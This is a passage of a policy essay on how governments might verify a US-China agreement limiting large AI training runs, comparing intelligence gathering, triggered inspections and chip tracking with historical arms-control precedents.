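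Inspectors could not fully rule out hidden data centers however many visits they made, because they may have gone to the wrong buildings. Coe and Vaynman think critics exaggerate this problem, because inspectors could have watched every plausible site in Iraq for far less than the war cost. American investigators did search Iraq that thoroughly after the invasion, but the country was under occupation, and neither China nor the United States would give foreigners that kind of access.

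Daley suggests a more modest agreement that would only require the United States and China to declare very large training runs and let each other monitor them. It would aim to prevent surprises rather than stop AI development. Daley warns that better technology might not make even this agreement easier, because AI that helps analysts find violations also helps them extract unrelated secrets from the same data.

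### How much time would a warning give?

Fordow and the Syrian reactor took years to build, so governments had time to watch, check and argue. Training an AI model can be much faster. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed would perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, in about seven hours, and 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor about five months after showing its evidence to the White House. In that time, the same cluster could perform about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

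Searchers would have more time if they found the site during construction, but their evidence would be weakest then because an unfinished data center may look like a warehouse. If the owner installed chips in an existing building, they might get almost no warning. Inspectors would also have trouble reconstructing what had happened once the servers were gone, because servers leave no residue like the uranium particles that inspectors found at Syria's bombed reactor. The empty building would still have an oversized power supply, however.

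Governments could save time by agreeing on their responses in advance. They could, for instance, decide which kinds of evidence would require the owner to switch off the site while inspectors traveled there. An innocent owner would lose a few days of computing, so the government demanding the shutdown might have to pay compensation if it was wrong.

### Who gets to see the evidence?

Few countries could conduct this kind of search. Carnegie and Carson name the United States as the leader in intelligence collection and list eight others with strong capabilities, including China, Russia and Israel. Most parties to a global agreement would have to trust what one of these countries told them, and no small country could independently check on the United States or China.

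Public records reveal much more about American data centers than about Chinese ones. Coe and Vaynman find that the United States complained of a similar imbalance with the Soviet Union during the Cold War, so it pressed for inspections while the Soviet Union resisted them. The United States would probably gain more than China from inspections of AI sites, so China has reason to ask for something in return.

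An inspectorate could depend less on the major powers by buying commercial satellite images and accepting tips from every member. It would still rely on a few governments for the secret material that might show what a building is for.

### Where intelligence fits in an agreement

The designs below give intelligence progressively less of the work.

| Design | What the other state must accept | What it could establish | When it could start |
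|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence alone | Nothing | The location of some large sites, but rarely what they compute | Now |
| Intelligence that triggers inspections | Visits to suspected sites | Whether a particular building contains AI chips | Once there is an agreement and an inspectorate |
| Intelligence behind chip tracking and monitoring of declared sites | Records of chips and devices in its data centers | What most chips are doing and roughly how many are missing | Partly at once, the rest after a few years' work |

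In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that satellites and spies can give a general picture of a country's AI activity, such as its investment in computing and power. They consider these methods of little use for checking whether a country follows rules about computations, because outsiders rarely learn in detail what another country's chips are doing. They propose putting monitoring hardware in declared data centers and running the sensitive checks in a jointly verified facility. They think this could be ready within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

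Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about intelligence. They count it as one of six layers of verification, along with security features in chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, and interviews. They think a full version of any one layer could verify an agreement by itself. That seems optimistic for intelligence, since they describe its effectiveness as unclear. They also say it is more adversarial than the other layers and harder for third countries to verify.

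Combining inspections with intelligence helps protect sources, because inspectors can confirm what is in a building without revealing who pointed them to it. This doesn't help when the first accusation must be convincing before inspectors are allowed in. Chip tracking can provide grounds for an inspection without relying on a secret source. If a country's records were short by 20,000 chips, an inspectorate could ask about the missing chips without mentioning an informant. Tracking also limits how many chips a hidden site could contain, so the agreement could survive if spies missed one.

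The third design is therefore the strongest, but it isn't available yet because governments would first have to agree on tracking, build the devices and let foreigners install them. Harack and colleagues consider rules on data center computations unverifiable today. For now, intelligence is the only means of verification available.

Governments have good reason to start with intelligence, because it needs no one's consent and agencies already have the staff and satellites. A government may set chips aside before a deal, when its suppliers and builders have less reason to be careful, so that is the best time to watch it. An early estimate of the other side's computing power would also help negotiators decide whether an agreement is worth having. If they reach one, analysts can check the other side's first declarations against years of their own records.

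History offers some support for this order. The naval treaties worked for over a decade without inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count launchers. Baker notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones.

The first limits on AI would then have to be ones that intelligence can check. A ban on undeclared sites above 100 MW might be realistic, while a limit of 16 chips would not. Governments would also have to keep the search from ruining the later stages. If China caught American hackers in the control system of a power station, it would be less likely to let American inspectors into its data centers.
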